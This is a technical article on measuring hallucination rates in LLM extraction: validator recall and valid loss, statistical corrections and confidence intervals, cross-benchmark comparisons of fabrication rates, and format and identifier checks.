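### The rate that remains after validation

The hallucination rate after validation depends on three quantities. The initial rate, *h*, is the share of items returned by the model that are hallucinated. Validator recall, *r*, is the share of hallucinated items that the validator catches. The third quantity, *s*, is the share of correct items that the validator keeps. Valid loss, the share of correct items it wrongly deletes, is 1 − *s*.

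If the model returns N items, N × h of them are hallucinated, and N × h × (1 − r) of those remain after validation. The validator also keeps N × (1 − h) × s correct items. The residual hallucination rate, *h'*, is the number of remaining hallucinated items divided by the number of all remaining items. N cancels out, which leaves

h' = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)s)

Suppose a model returns 1,000 items, of which 100 are hallucinated, and the validator deletes 90 of the hallucinated items and 27 of the 900 correct ones.

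| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the model | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Deleted by the validator | 90 | 27 | 117 |
| Kept | 10 | 873 | 883 |

Recall is 90%, valid loss is 3%, and the hallucination rate falls from 10% to 10 in 883, or 1.1%.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, meaning the number of hallucinated items for each correct one:

h' / (1 − h') = h / (1 − h) × (1 − r) / s

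Validation multiplies the odds that an item is hallucinated by (1 − r)/s, which is about 0.10 in this example, whatever the initial rate. If half of the items had been hallucinated, the same validator would have left a rate of 9.3%. A low rate after validation may therefore reflect a model that rarely hallucinates more than a good validator. To lower the rate, a validator has to delete a larger share of the hallucinated items than of the correct ones. If the two shares are equal, (1 − r)/s is 1 and the rate stays the same, as it would with random deletion.

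The residual rate barely reflects valid loss. A validator that caught the same 90 hallucinated items but deleted half of the correct ones would leave a rate of 2.2%, which still looks good, although the database would have lost 450 facts. If researchers calculate the rate per field and the validator replaces deleted values with null, valid loss doesn't affect the rate at all, because the denominator stays the same. The rate falls by 90% however many correct values are lost, and those losses would show up only in a separate count of omissions.

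Even a low hallucination rate per item can leave many documents with an error. If errors were independent and each document had ten items, the share of documents with at least one hallucinated item would be 1 − (1 − h)^10, where h is the rate per item. In the example, validation would lower this share from 65% to 11%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the actual share is usually lower than the formula predicts.

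A validator's recall depends on the kinds of errors in the data. For the metformin record, a search of the note catches only two of the four hallucinated items, because the other two terms appear in the note. Recall is 50%, and the hallucination rate falls from 80% to 67% (two of three items). If every error had been an invented drug or disease, the same search would have caught all four.

### Why the share of deleted items is not a hallucination rate

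Without a reference to check against, it is tempting to report the share of items that the validator deleted as the model's hallucination rate. The deleted share, *d*, mixes two kinds of items:

d = hr + (1 − h)(1 − s)

The first term is the hallucinated items the validator caught, and the second is the correct items it deleted by mistake. In the example, d is 11.7%, close to the true 10%, but only because the validator is good. A poor validator could catch 30 of the 100 hallucinated items and delete 87 correct ones. It would also delete 11.7% of the items, but 7.9% of the remaining items would be hallucinated instead of 1.1%.

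Anyone who knows r and s can work backwards from the deleted share to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For a validator, it becomes

h = (d − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1)

In the example this gives (0.117 − 0.03) / 0.87, which is the correct 10%.

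To measure r and s, people have to label a sample of items that the validator has also judged, and this calibration set adds its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge model that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If that judge approves 30% of all answers, a margin of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable with a weaker judge, because the denominator r + s − 1 gets close to zero. If r is 60% and s is 50%, an error of one percentage point in the deleted share changes the estimate by ten points. The correction also assumes that r and s are the same in the calibration set as in the rest of the data, which may not hold if the kinds of errors differ.

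The correction does not help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge model that monitored AI agents as they handled transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns and reported a rate of 0% for one batch. The paper argues that such a result puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data.

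Scoring the remaining items with the same validator is also uninformative. The validator has already accepted all 883, so if it classifies them the same way again, the measured residual rate will be 0%, even though ten of the items are hallucinations that it cannot recognise.

Research on search engines has measured this kind of circularity. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reordered the results of competing search systems using Umbrela, a tool in which a language model rates how relevant a document is to a query. When the same Umbrela ratings were also used to score the reordered results, the scores were much higher than those based on human ratings, which were between 0.68 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reordering the results with Umbrela did improve them by human standards, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), so the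 model is useful inside the system. But the paper advises against also evaluating the system with the same procedure or a closely related one, which would presumably rule out using the validator's underlying model with a slightly different prompt.

### Deciding which items are hallucinated

All of these rates depend on an independent source of truth. One option is to have experts read the documents, which is slow. Annotators for ExtractBench spent 56 hours on seven company filings, and the experts in the sensor study needed about 39 minutes per paper.

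Experts also disagree about the correct annotation. One paper in the sensor study used pollution data from a monitoring centre in Shanghai, and GPT-4o reported no sensor. One expert thought the centre's monitoring stations should count as a sensor, while the other argued that the paper described only a database. They agreed on the second view and changed the reference. In a few other cases, they accepted values that the model had inferred, so these were not counted as hallucinations. These decisions may well be right, but the experts made them after seeing the model's answers, which could have made them more lenient.

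Researchers usually report how often two annotators agree, but raw agreement can be misleading when almost all items belong to one class. If 95% of items are supported and two annotators each approve 95% of them at random, they will agree on about 90% of items without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Usman had a second judge model check the scoring of the prose answers. The two judges agreed on 93% of them, but kappa was only 0.61, which implies that they would have agreed on about 82% by chance. Ferguson and colleagues had three annotators and reviewed all the annotations, but they do not report how often the annotators agreed.

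The other option is to build inputs in which the fact is known to be absent, as Usman did with posts whose replies were withheld. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts with a database of invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, and a program then writes the documents from templates. Some questions are about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. Others are about people who are not in any document, so any specific answer must be a fabrication. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that look up facts in a collection of documents. It uses questions whose answers are verified to be absent from the collection, and counts any answer as a violation, even a true one.

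This method needs no annotators and its results are hard to dispute, but it produces a rate per empty field. The designer of an artificial test chooses how many fields are empty, so users who want a rate per field have to multiply by the share of empty fields in their own documents. Questions about absent facts also do not test for negation errors or values copied from the wrong place. Roig claims only that a system that fails on artificial documents will also fail on real ones, and passing his test does not guarantee success in practice.

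### How much data a rate needs

Items from the same document are not independent. A confusing table or an unusual layout can cause ten errors, so 1,000 items from 20 documents give a less reliable estimate of a model's hallucination rate than 1,000 items from 500 documents. In the sensor study, 16 of the 39 invented values came from one paper with four sensors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which take these groups into account. For items that are either hallucinated or not, the formula amounts to

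SE = √(Σ (e_c − n_c × h)²) / N

Here n_c is the number of items in document c, e_c is how many of them are hallucinated, and N is the total number of items. If errors are spread evenly, each difference in the brackets is small. A document with far more errors than expected makes the sum much larger.

For the sensor study, with fields in place of items, the ordinary formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 4.6% around the rate of 3.5%. Grouping fields by paper doubles the standard error and widens the interval to between 1.4% and 5.7%. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the clustered formula understates uncertainty when there is little data, and the sensor study has only 17 papers with a sensor.

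Resampling by document is an alternative that also works for corrected rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares peer reviews by people and language models, uses this method. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, with replacement, from their set of 82 and recalculated the rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. In each round, they also varied the judge model's estimated error rates, which they had measured on only 164 examples, before applying the Rogan–Gladen correction.

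The same resampling procedure can compare rates before and after validation. Each round should use the same documents for both rates, because a document with many hallucinated items before validation is also likely to have more than other documents afterwards. Like the clustered formula, resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small.

When a sample contains no errors, the ordinary standard error, √(h(1 − h)/n), is zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain even though the real rate may be above zero. If the real rate is h, the probability of finding no errors in n independent items is (1 − h)^n, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/n. Zero errors in 300 items are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error.

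Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which remains valid when there are no errors, or a Bayesian equivalent. Usman uses Wilson intervals. With escape values, GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in 40 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 9%. The 3/n rule gives a lower upper limit, 7.5%, because it puts the full 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between two.

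Roig's results show how easily a perfect score can disappear. In a test with documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, the open model GLM-4.5 fabricated no answers to questions about absent facts. There were only about 11 such questions, each asked eight times. If all 88 answers were independent, the true rate could be up to 3.4%. If the repeated answers were always the same, only the 11 questions would count, and the limit would be 27%. In a larger test with four sets of 150 questions, the model fabricated 2.1% of the time. (The paper gives the length of the documents in this test as 32,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 in another. The total number of tokens processed fits the shorter length.)

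The 3/n rule assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker has a recall of r, the upper limit on the hallucination rate rises to about 3/(n × r). For example, if a judge model catches a fifth of hallucinated items and flags none in a sample of 300, the upper limit is 5% instead of 1%.

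## Hallucination rates across models, datasets and kinds of item

Published hallucination rates for unvalidated output range from below 1% to above 90%, partly because models differ. In the largest test, the worst model invented answers more than 60 times as often as the best. The rest of the spread comes from differences in the tests' questions, definitions of an error and denominators. The most informative studies therefore test many models on the same documents and questions.

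### Questions about people and clauses that do not exist

The largest of these comparisons uses RIKER, the method of writing leases and other business documents from a database of invented facts. Roig first applied it to 33 models in a study dated December 2025. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with more questions.

A model's fabrication rate is its error rate on questions that the documents don't answer. Some of these questions are about people whom no document mentions, and the correct answer is "Unknown". The program picks their names from the same pool as the names in the documents, so they look just as plausible. Other questions are about optional details that a document lacks, such as a pet deposit, and the correct answer is "N/A". The program uses the database to find which details are missing. A model's grounding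 score is its accuracy on questions whose answer is in one of the documents.

The table shows some of the March results in percent. Input length is in tokens, and 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 English words. The grounding scores are for the shortest input. Each fabrication rate is the lowest the model reached at any setting, so ordinary users would probably see higher rates.

| Model | Grounding | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
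|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72 | 1.19 | 3.19 | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.07 | 3.37 | 12.43 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.44 | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.05 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.19 | 26.49 | 30.49 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08 | 26.51 | 30.62 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73 | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.96 | 39.98 | 32.15 | Not tested |
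| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.95 | 49.50 | 56.67 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.39 | 78.27 | 85.76 | Not tested |

With the shortest input, only seven of the 35 models fabricated less than 10% of the time, and the median model did so about 25% of the time. Model size did not reliably predict the rate, and the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters did worse than the one with 8 billion. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training, which is plausible, but he compared finished models and did not vary their training. He also tested no commercial models.

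Small differences in the table mean little. The published percentages imply about 63 questions of this type at 32,000 tokens, each asked eight times, so GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% would be six invented answers out of 504. GLM 4.5 Air would have given 17. But the gap between either model and the median is much too large to be chance.

Rates for the same model can also differ a lot between the two studies. Qwen3 Next fabricated 40.9% of the time in the December study and 7.04% in the March one at the same input length. Roig attributes the higher figure to the small number of questions, about 11. At 128,000 tokens, the two studies report nearly the same rate for DeepSeek V3 (30.4% and 30.49%) but very different rates for Llama 3.1 8B (71.3% and 32.15%).

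The software that runs a model can affect how often it fabricates. In March, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time on one group of servers and 6.35% on another, with the same prompts. The other models gave similar results on both groups. Roig suspects that the servers had different versions of vLLM, the program that ran the models.

### How a model can read well and still invent

In the December study, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of the questions about single documents at 128,000 tokens, and fabricated answers to 30.4% of the questions that had no answer in the text. The two figures measure different abilities. A model can answer a question about the rent by finding the right passage, but to decline a question about a missing pet deposit, it has to conclude that no such passage exists. A model that always gave an answer could get every question of the first kind right and would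 still get every question of the second kind wrong.

In the March results, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same grounding score, but their fabrication rates are 3.37% and 49.50%. The two models would therefore score nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions. No model combined a low fabrication rate with a low grounding score, since every model that fabricated less than 20% of the time had a grounding score of at least 91%.

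A high fabrication rate does more damage to a database when more fields have no answer in the source. Suppose a schema has 100 fields and a model performs like DeepSeek-V3, leaving a field blank whenever it misses a stated fact. If the source answers 50 of the fields, the record will contain about 44 correct values and 15 invented ones, so a quarter of its values will be hallucinated. If the source answers 90, the record will contain about 79 correct values and three invented ones, so 4% will be hallucinated.

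These question-answering tests only partly match extraction. Answering the question about the pet deposit is almost the same as filling in an optional field. The question about a non-existent employee has no counterpart in most extraction, where the model lists the people it finds instead of receiving a name to look up. Roig combines both kinds of question in one rate, so there is no separate rate for the kind closer to extraction.

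The models also had to find the right document in a large collection, which is harder than reading a single lease. But they answered one question at a time and had no form to complete. In Usman's PhantomFill results, required form fields raised GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 2% to 100%. The RIKER rates are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how many values in a particular database will be wrong.

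### Longer inputs and higher temperatures

When inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell for seven. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had higher rates there than at 32,000, with a median increase of about ten percentage points. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only three points, whereas GLM 4.6, one of the best models at 32,000 tokens, fabricated answers to most of the unanswerable questions at 200,000. The longer inputs also contained more documents and came with different questions, so length may not explain the whole increase. In practice, longer inputs usually also contain more documents that resemble each other.

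The effect of temperature is less clear. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one, and users often choose this setting hoping for fewer errors. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at zero in 42 combinations and at one of the higher temperatures in 48.

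The count does not support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. Three of the four temperature settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the least fabrication about 75% of the time. This happened only 53% of the time, so a temperature of zero did best more often than chance would predict. Differences in overall accuracy were small, rarely more than three percentage points for a given model.

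At a temperature of zero, models given long inputs more often repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its answers at a temperature of zero, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1. In extraction, this would produce a malformed record.

### Large schemas and long records

ExtractBench is closer to ordinary extraction, because the models have to turn a whole PDF into a JSON record. Ferguson and colleagues gave six commercial models 35 documents of five types, each type with its own schema. The last column gives the share of all fields that passed, counting every field in an invalid record as a failure.

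| Documents | Fields in the schema | Average length of the correct record | Valid records | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 tokens | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 tokens | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 tokens | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 31 | 3,222 tokens | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company filings | 369 | 24,418 tokens | 0% | 0% |

Ferguson and colleagues identify the number of fields as the main predictor of failure, but record length fits the results at least as well. The schema for research papers has only 16 fields, yet most of its records were invalid, apparently because the model must write out the papers' long reference lists. Five document types are too few to separate the two explanations.

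Some of the failures were unrelated to how well the models read the documents. The two Claude models produced no records for the credit agreements because their interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. The other four models produced a valid record for every agreement and passed 84% of the fields. For the company filings, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of an extra comma, which a simple program could delete, and 19 returned nothing. Ferguson and colleagues did not repair and score the records with extra commas, so the 0% does not show how accurate their contents were.

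The sports outputs, by contrast, were valid JSON, but most of their content was scored as wrong. Here too, the score overstates the errors, because the schema nests athletes inside lists and a structural mismatch can make a whole list fail. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the individual values were often largely correct. A failed field can also contain an omission, a value copied from the wrong place or an invented value, and the published results do not separate them, so the share of failed fields is not a hallucination rate.

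The researchers repeated the test with the providers' own versions of constrained decoding. The share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, largely because the providers' systems rejected some schemas as too complex, including the one for CVs. Results were mixed where a system accepted the schema. For example, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

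### Labels and citations from memory

Some of the most striking rates come from tests without any source text. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models how much is known about 200 species of bacteria that do not exist. A quarter of the names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and a quarter were invented Latin. The rest combined a real genus with an invented species name, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum", or an invented genus with a real species name. The models could answer "limited", "moderate", "extensive" or "NA", and were instructed to choose "NA" for any name they did not recognise.

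Across all models, 33.6% of the 11,399 answers included a claim to some knowledge of an invented species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger GPT-5 had a rate of 2.5%.

These figures measure claims to know a species, which is a milder error than inventing its shape or metabolism. A model that answered "limited" may have treated the name as that of an obscure but real bacterium. The best score may also partly reflect caution, since GPT-5 nano answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models when Münch and colleagues asked about real species.

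Prompt wording affected weak models most. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species with a short prompt, and 97.5% with a longer prompt that added an instruction to answer "NA". The rate fell to 74% with a third version that also defined each level of knowledge by concrete criteria, such as fewer than ten scientific articles for "limited".

A measured hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references on intensive care for brain injuries and diseases, which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 wrote from memory. Of these, 28.3% matched no existing publication, while 55.0% contained at least one inaccuracy. Neither figure predicts how often a model would invent a reference when copying a bibliography from a paper, since the paper would supply the correct details.

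### Entities and triples

Rates are mostly lower when the model is given a source text, but they depend heavily on how the items are checked. In *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) had three small models extract triples from about 20 passages of a survey about language models. A program flagged any triple whose subject or object it could not find in the passage, allowing for differences of up to two characters.

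When the prompt included a few examples, the program flagged 7.9% of the triples from Llama 3 8B, 13.2% from Starling 7B and 28% from Mistral 7B. It also flagged 7.2% of the triples written by human annotators, who had shortened some words to their stems. Llama's rate is therefore barely distinguishable from the test's false-positive rate. When the program allowed differences of three characters, Llama's rate fell to 0.6% and the annotators' rate fell to 2.6%.

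Fine-tuning on human-written triples raised the rates to between 29.8% and 50.4%. The models may have learned to reword terms as the annotators did, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because the rates stayed above 20% under the looser rule. The fine-tuned Llama model of Zhan and colleagues invented no entities, but it had to copy out the whole sentence, which leaves less room for rewording.

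Codes for entities are a harder case. Born and colleagues found that all their models invented SNOMED CT codes for the same terms, although the codes differed. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, one answer was 787-2, which is the code for this measurement in another catalogue. Another answer was 33728-7, which stands for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both count as non-existent SNOMED CT codes, but only the second has the wrong meaning.

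*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports a low rate of hallucinated evidence passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a passage with every triple, and a program compared the passages with the text of the papers. Excluding material from tables and figures, 0.63% to 1.44% of the passages had no close match, depending on the similarity threshold. Gemini therefore rarely made up a quotation, but string matching cannot show whether a genuine quotation supports the triple.

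### Are relations invented more often than entities?

A relation seems easier to get wrong than an entity, because the model has to identify how two things are connected, not just copy their names. Benchmarks for knowledge graphs (databases of linked triples) do not establish whether this is true, because many of them check relations and entities in different ways.

*LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* gives separate rates for hallucinated subjects, objects and relations. A subject or object counts as hallucinated if it does not match the text, but a relation counts as hallucinated if it is not on the list of permitted relations, so the relation rate measures a different kind of error. In one of the paper's examples, "driven by" counts as a hallucinated relation because it is not on the list, even though the words are in the report. If "owns" were on the list, a triple in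 which one company owns another would pass the relation check even if the report described the two as competitors.

Text2KGBench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has a similar measure that counts how many triples use a permitted relation but does not check whether the subject and object are of the right type for that relation (*AutoOntic*, 2026). The benchmark's answer key can also omit facts that are in the text.

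Other benchmarks give one score to a whole triple or graph. *TextMineX* (2025), which covers reports on landmine clearance, averages a hallucination rate with four measures of similarity to the reference. A rise of 20 percentage points in a model's normalised hallucination rate could lower the combined score by only four points. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations from omissions, and accepts a generated graph as a match if it is at least 95% similar to the reference.

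The fairest method is to have people judge each part of a triple against the same text. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* did this for 64 triples extracted by GPT-5, half of them linked to failed fact checks. Invented parts appeared only in that half, where they made up four of the 96 parts (4.2%), too few to compare subjects, relations and objects. The rate per triple is higher, between 6% and 13% of that half, because the four invented parts must be spread over two to four triples.

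The best hint that models invent relations more often than entities is the earlier result for Qwen2.5-14B, which assigned a relation to 96.9% of unrelated pairs of terms. But that test supplied the entities, so the model could not invent any. Whether models invent relations more often in ordinary extraction is still an open question.

### Clinical fields

Extraction from short clinical notes can be very accurate. *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 to extract four descriptions of each child's anatomy from a Chinese hospital's notes. A reviewer compared the results with the notes for 500 randomly chosen cases. Any extraction with a false or invented detail scored 0%, and an incomplete one lost points in proportion to what was missing. The four fields averaged 99.6%, 99.18%, 98.94%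 and 93.43%.

These scores do not include a separate hallucination rate, but they set an upper limit on it. If every lost point came from a false or invented detail, such details would affect at most 0.4% of extractions for the best field (two cases) and 6.6% for the worst. The true rates are lower if some extractions were merely incomplete.

There are reasons for caution. The only reviewer was an engineer with experience of clinical data, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The notes came from a single department that mostly performs four operations. The model also had to return the original wording with each description, a safeguard that many extraction systems lack.

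### Which rates are comparable

The table collects rates from before any validation. Ranges cover different models unless the last column gives another reason.

| Study | Model | Data | Kind of item | What counts as hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | 35 open-weight models | Artificial business documents, 32,000 tokens | Answers to questions | Answer to a question that has none | 1.2–78.3% |
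| Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 research papers | Field values | Value for an empty field, divided by all fields | 3.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 | 500 surgical cases | Clinical descriptions | False or invented detail | At most 0.4–6.6%, by field |
| Born and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and two Claude models | Hospital discharge summaries | Clinical codes | Code that does not exist | 10.9–19.3% |
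| Sternfeld and colleagues | Three small models, not fine-tuned | About 20 passages from a survey | Triples | Subject or object not in the text | 7.9–28% |
| Scidonia | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro | Eight documents | Relations | Cited phrase does not support the relation | 11.5%, 1.0%, 0.5% |
| *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* | GPT-5 | 32 triples linked to failed fact checks | Parts of triples | No basis in the cited passage | 4.2% |
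| *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Climate papers | Evidence passages | No close match in the paper | 0.6–1.4%, by threshold |
| Münch and colleagues | 57 models | 200 invented species, no source | Labels | Any answer except "NA" | 0.5–92% |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | 300 references, no source | Citations | No such publication | 28.3% |

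Models within a row can be compared if they had the same data and the same scoring, as in the studies by Roig, Münch and colleagues, and Scidonia. Even then, readers also need a measure of how many correct answers each model gave, because a model that gives few answers can have a low rate. Rates from different rows are not comparable. For example, the table does not show that Qwen3 is more reliable than GPT-5.2, because Qwen3 copied descriptions from short notes, while GPT-5.2 had to produce numerical codes.

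Comparisons between studies can be misleading. GPT-5.4 had by far the highest hallucination rate of the three models in Scidonia's test, but it ranked first for accuracy in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose current version covers seven models. The models extracted triples from 17 papers on children's mental well-being, and GPT-4.1 rated the triples' accuracy from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored 4.83 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.57.

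Both results may be right. Chen and colleagues gave the models three sentences at a time, with the previous three for context, so a model had few opportunities to link a fact to the wrong passage. Such wrong links were GPT-5.4's typical error in Scidonia's test, where most of its unsupported relations came from a single Wikipedia article. The scoring differed too. Chen and colleagues describe hallucinated content as rare but give no percentage, and one cannot be calculated from an average score. A score of 4.83 could mean that most triples had trivial flaws, or that 3.4% of them were worthless and the rest were perfect.

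## Checking the format and the permitted vocabulary

A program can reject some hallucinated items without reading the source. It can test whether a record is readable, whether its fields match the schema, whether each value is on the permitted list, whether each identifier exists, and whether the numbers make physical sense. These checks take very little compute, but an invented value with the right form passes all of them.

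*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, a database of perovskite solar cells that adds data from new papers automatically. Claude Sonnet 4 reads each paper and writes a record for every cell, including its efficiency, voltage, materials and manufacturing steps. A typed data model specifies what each field can hold. For example, an efficiency must be a number with the unit "%", and a cell's architecture must come from a fixed list. If the output does not fit the data model, the program repeats the request with the error message attached, up to three times. It then checks the numbers and deletes values or whole cell records that fail. By January 2026, the pipeline had added 7,816 cells from 2,582 papers to an older, hand-compiled database.

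### Parsing and schema conformity

The check that takes the least compute tries to parse the model's raw reply into data. The program then compares the data with the schema and rejects missing fields, values of the wrong type and text that is too long.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested a loop like PERLA's on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Of 3,997 replies, 28.2% failed the check, although Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. With up to three retries per step, 948 of 973 runs finished with valid output.

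In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped the JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that chat programs use to display code. Deleting the fence is safe because it doesn't change the contents. But only 48.0% of the fenced records were valid after Verma removed it, and most of the others had text over a length limit. The error message covered only the unreadable JSON, so the model got no information about the length until a later attempt. Haiku ran out of retries 24 times, always on a field that had already been too long in its first reply. Removing the fence before writing the error message would avoid this delay, though Verma did not test whether it leads to more valid records.

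Most of these failures are unrelated to hallucination, and strict rules can reject faithful values. One rule required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected "888_7th_avenue", although the entity's name was a street address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma raised the limits and rechecked the stored replies, all 18 of Sonnet's length failures passed.

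PERLA runs its model at a temperature of zero, where the same request normally produces the same reply, so its retries rely on the error message to change the request. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends stating the specific problem, limiting the number of attempts and stopping when the model repeats itself. In the interactive tasks of *Failing to Explore* (2026), however, retrying without showing the error worked better, because models that were shown it often repeated the invalid request.

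### Permitted values

If a field has a list of permitted values, the program rejects anything else. Such errors are rare in current models and made up only eight of Verma's 1,126 failures. Constrained decoding, which PERLA also uses, can prevent them altogether, but it cannot stop a model from choosing a permitted value that the source does not support.

In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a Llama model occasionally invented diagnosis codes when it had no list of permitted codes. Providing one with definitions improved its results considerably. However, with the list, the model inferred a cough from a note that mentioned only "congested respirations". Cough was a permitted symptom, so a check against the list would accept it.

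### Looking up identifiers

For vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, a pipeline can prompt the model for an identifier and check that it exists, or prompt it only for the name and look up the identifier with a program.

*Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a program to find the identifiers. For example, the model copies "garlic powder" from a recipe as a food item. SPIRES sends the name to a search service for ontologies, which are catalogues of concepts and the relations between them, and receives the identifier FOODON:03301844 from a food ontology. It then checks that the schema allows that ontology and, if the schema permits only certain entries, that this is one of them.

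The researchers tried this on 100 random terms from the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. GPT-3.5-turbo alone returned three correct identifiers, and with SPIRES it returned 98. The inputs were the ontology's own names for the terms, which made the test easier in one respect. On a disease ontology, GPT-4-turbo with SPIRES got only 18 of 100 right, partly because it changed some names, for example by shortening "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage".

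Lookup also accepts a real name that does not appear in the text. SPIRES extracted a claim about lisinopril from a title about angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors, the class of blood-pressure drugs that includes lisinopril. Caufield and colleagues note that other literature supports the claim, but the title does not contain it.

Models often get identifiers wrong because most are arbitrary numbers that they have to memorise. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) cites an accuracy of 8% for GPT-4o on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, ChatGPT-4o described images of patients with 117 terms from this ontology. Forty of the terms did not exist and 67 had the wrong identifier, so at least 27 genuine terms had the wrong identifier. To catch such mismatches, a program has to compare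 the model's term with the official name for the identifier.

### How much an existence check removes

Born and colleagues report how often the models' SNOMED CT codes agreed with the reference, first for all codes and then for only those that exist. The difference between the two results shows the effect a program would have by deleting the non-existent codes. In this test, the models received the exact phrases to code.

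| Model | Codes that do not exist | Agreement, all codes | Agreement, existing codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |

Deletion removes all of the non-existent codes and none of the correct ones, but between 48% and 65% of the remaining codes still disagree with the reference. The reference itself favours the company's own system.

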